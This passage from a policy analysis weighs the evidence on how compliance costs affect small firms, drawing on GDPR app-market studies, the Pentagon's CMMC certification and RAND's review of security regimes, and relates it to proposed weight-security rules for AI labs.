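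Janßen and colleagues also had no control group. Of the apps made by EU developers, 42% left the store in the year after the law took effect. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. They take these similar rates as a sign of how far the law reached, but one would also expect similar rates if the apps had left for reasons unrelated to European law.

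Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that many apps may have left Google's store because of Google's own purge, not the GDPR. In December 2017, Google announced that it would start removing outdated apps, which it had never done on a large scale. The number of apps in the store fell by more than 116,000 on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues considered some of Google's other policies, but not this purge. They found that apps asking for sensitive data left at almost twice the rate of other apps, which suggests that the GDPR contributed, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The claim that the law drove out a third of all apps is therefore weak.

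The evidence on new apps is better because the number arriving on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's purge can't explain. The decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were planning ahead or because the market was getting crowded. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed. These answers suggest the law had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than 47%. The effect may also have lasted, since only about 60,000 new apps a quarter arrived on Google's store in 2020, compared with roughly 200,000 before the decline.

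The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of use, so most people would hardly have missed them. The apps that nobody launched matter more, because they would apparently have been about as popular as the others. The groups of apps launched after the GDPR had 45% less use relative to the size of the market, and the number of apps launched fell only slightly more. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a costly law would mostly prevent failures, and use would fall much less than the number of apps.

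This is a good argument for exempting small AI developers, since nobody knows which of them will turn out to matter. The GDPR differs from most of the AI rules. It applied to a student with one free app as well as to Google, and it both raised developers' costs and reduced what they could earn from advertising. SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties, and a duty to guard weights doesn't stop anyone from selling access to a model.

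### The Pentagon's certificate

Since 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a federal security standard, including rules on staff training and two-factor logins. For years the government mostly accepted contractors' own statements that they complied. The Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

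The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether defense contractors meet its security requirements. At Level 1, companies that hold only routine contract information assess themselves every year. At Level 2, which covers sensitive information, most companies would need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds a government inspection for the most important programmes.

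DefenseScoop reported the Pentagon's estimates for Level 1. Lazarus Alliance, which sells compliance services, gives matching figures and adds those for Level 2.

| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, by the firm itself, yearly | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, by the firm itself, every three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, by an outside assessor, every three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

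The first section used invented figures to illustrate a fixed cost, and these are real ones. A larger firm pays only about an eighth more than a small one for the outside assessment, and at Level 1 it pays less. Over the three years that a certificate lasts, the assessment would cost 1.7% of sales for a supplier that sells $2 million worth of parts a year, and 0.002% for one that sells $2 billion. According to CSIS, only about $31,000 of the small firm's cost goes to the assessor. The rest is mostly its own staff's time on preparation and paperwork.

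The table leaves out the cost of the security itself. SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimates that the total can reach $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The agency was campaigning against the requirement, so its estimates may be high. The Pentagon excluded security costs because contractors should have been paying them since 2017. That is fair accounting, but a firm that had been ignoring the standard would still have to pay them. Similarly, an AI lab that has kept its 2023 promise to guard its weights would pay mainly to prove that it complies, while a lab founded since then would have to pay for the security as well.

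### Did suppliers leave?

Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended them on 13 July after government research suggested that they would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The SBA said that many firms had left or were considering leaving, but didn't say how many were in each group. The Pentagon then asked for comments and received more than 1,100. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that over half supported the suspension, though firms that dislike a rule are more likely to comment on it.

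Officials clearly believed that small suppliers would leave. There is no count of those that did, and most of the expected departures had not yet happened when the Pentagon acted. The administration also wanted to reduce bureaucracy in military purchasing, which gave it other reasons to accept the small firms' account. Still, small firms with a government agency on their side stopped a security requirement that the Pentagon had spent seven years preparing, which counts against the theory that incumbents control such rules.

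The suspension also lets contractors go back to assessing themselves, subject to some government spot checks, even though self-assessment had failed before. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Much of the trouble came from how people applied the rule. The Pentagon expected most small firms to need only Level 1. But large contractors, which risk penalties if a supplier leaks something, began demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work didn't involve sensitive information, in case it did later. Some Pentagon offices also asked for outside assessments early. Websites seem to have behaved similarly under the GDPR, and a hospital or an army contractor might also hold an AI lab to rules from which it is exempt.

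There were also too few assessors. In late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations. According to a Lazarus Alliance table, about 76,600 firms would need an outside certificate, or more than 830 per organisation. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage. A shortage raises prices and makes firms wait. The wait is worst for a company seeking its first contract, because it has to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can earn anything. A law covering a dozen frontier labs wouldn't need thousands of assessors, though the labs might still have to wait for the few who are qualified.

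### RAND's comparison of security regimes

In their 2025 report for RAND, Mitch and colleagues used official audits and other published research to compare how American security rules worked for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals, the power grid, payment cards and government contractors. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about how the government could help labs protect themselves. Few of the interviewees worked at an AI lab at the time.

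The report identifies four elements that a regime needs to get companies to comply. The table gives an example of what happened where each was weak.

| Element | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| A capable body in charge | The health-privacy regulator's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose |
| Clear security requirements | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unrevised for more than ten years |
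| Independent checks | Health-care companies assessed themselves for years, until audits found widespread violations |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies didn't fully follow voluntary grid standards, and Congress authorised penalties in 2005 |

These findings are about compliance. Too little is public about companies' actual security for RAND to say which regime prevents the most thefts. In each case, a government or an industry had already decided to regulate, so the cases can't show whether regulation was worthwhile.

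RAND adds that requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and capacity. The chemical rules, whose legal authority lapsed in 2023, covered only sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances. Each of these sites had to meet 18 security goals but could choose its own methods. For example, a university that kept hazardous chemicals in one laboratory building could control access to that building without fencing off the campus.

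Flexible rules suit varied businesses, but they don't always help small ones. Small health-care providers struggled to write the risk assessments their rules required because they had no experts. A security manager told RAND that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow. A start-up may likewise prefer a checklist to the freedom that Europe's code allows. A law could offer both by including a standard set of measures that small labs may adopt without having to justify them.

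FedRAMP, the federal cloud-approval programme behind the 2025 export rule's security standards, has the tiers that RAND recommends. A service handling low-risk data meets the low standard, and one handling health or police records meets the high one. Even with these tiers, the programme has had trouble processing the growing number of applicants, and the delays led some agencies to use services it hadn't approved. A cloud company that doesn't want federal customers can stay out of FedRAMP, but it couldn't opt out of a general law.

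RAND also describes a consortium through which AI companies would certify one another's security, much as the payment-card industry sets its own standards. It expects this to burden companies less than a government regime would, but also to produce weaker standards. Auditors found that the electricity industry's standards left out parts of the federal cybersecurity guidance. A consortium could also keep newcomers out, because its first members would be today's leading labs, which could set terms for later arrivals.

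### Tiers, grants, enclaves and deadlines

Governments have tried several ways to spare small firms the burden of these rules. Researchers haven't studied any of them as carefully as the GDPR, so the case for each rests mainly on arithmetic and on how officials and companies responded.

Tiered requirements probably save the most money. In Lazarus Alliance's table, 63% of defence suppliers need only Level 1. A small firm at that level pays about $18,000 over three years, compared with about $105,000 for an outside assessment at Level 2. The Pentagon sorts firms by the information they hold, while SB 53 sorts them by revenue. CSIS points out that a theft of weapons data does the same damage however small the victim is. If an AI law followed the Pentagon and sorted labs by what they had to protect, some small labs would face the full cost. Tiers also work only if large customers respect them,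 and the Pentagon's contractors didn't.

Public money can cover small labs' compliance costs without lowering the standard. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that small suppliers can spend on meeting CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity standard for contractors. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans that the government could forgive if a firm performs well. The federal government also gives small contractors free advice and training. Grants on this scale would mean little to a frontier lab but could matter a great deal to a university group that tests models or a small company that trains one to give away.

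A firm can also reduce the number of systems it has to protect. The CMMC rule in the Federal Register (2024) lets a contractor certify an enclave, a closed-off part of its network, and keep sensitive files only there. The same approach would suit a lab, since RAND's plan already calls for keeping weights on a few well-guarded systems. Several small labs could also share one secure facility. If it cost $50 million a year, ten labs could each pay $5 million. But they would have to trust the operator, and an operator owned by a leading lab or cloud company would be guarding its competitors' main asset.

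Deadlines have a more mixed record. Friedman (2025) reported in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* that the Pentagon phased in its rule over three years to limit the cost to small firms. But according to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the number of small firms affected would have risen from 1,104 in the first year to 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth, so most of the burden would have been delayed rather than spread out. The GDPR gave companies two years' notice, but most websites in Johnson and colleagues' study still waited until the last few days to change their vendors. A compliance period that starts when a company crosses a threshold would help a growing AI lab more than a long delay that ends for everyone on the same date.

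### Compliance costs and training costs

A few thousand euros in legal fees may determine whether someone releases an app they can write at home, but training a frontier AI model costs far more. SBA's highest cost estimate for a small contractor, $593,800, would be 0.6% of the $100 million in computing that brought a model under SB 1047. No investor who had agreed to pay for the training would pull out over that amount. On this point, the evidence supports the economist in Wei and colleagues' study who dismissed regulatory barriers.

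But CMMC Level 2 certification doesn't guarantee protection against the most capable states, and a lab that needed such protection would pay far more than an aircraft parts maker. Slower research would also be much of the burden, and none of these studies measured it. The comparison is therefore better evidence about audits and paperwork than about sealed networks and guarded buildings.

The defence suppliers' complaints are a fair warning for the small organisations around the frontier labs, but they apply less well to the labs themselves. If a university group with a budget of $2 million had to spend SBA's figure of about $600,000 before it could test a powerful model, that would take 30% of its budget in the first year. A company that adapts open-weight models would face the same problem if a law counted it as a developer.

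The percentage that security adds to training costs will also change as computing gets cheaper. Training a model at Europe's threshold cost about $10 million in 2024, so a $593,800 security programme would have added 6%. If the price of computing halves and security costs the same, the programme would add 12%. A threshold set in dollars would automatically exempt models that became cheap enough to train, but Europe's would still cover them because it counts computing operations.
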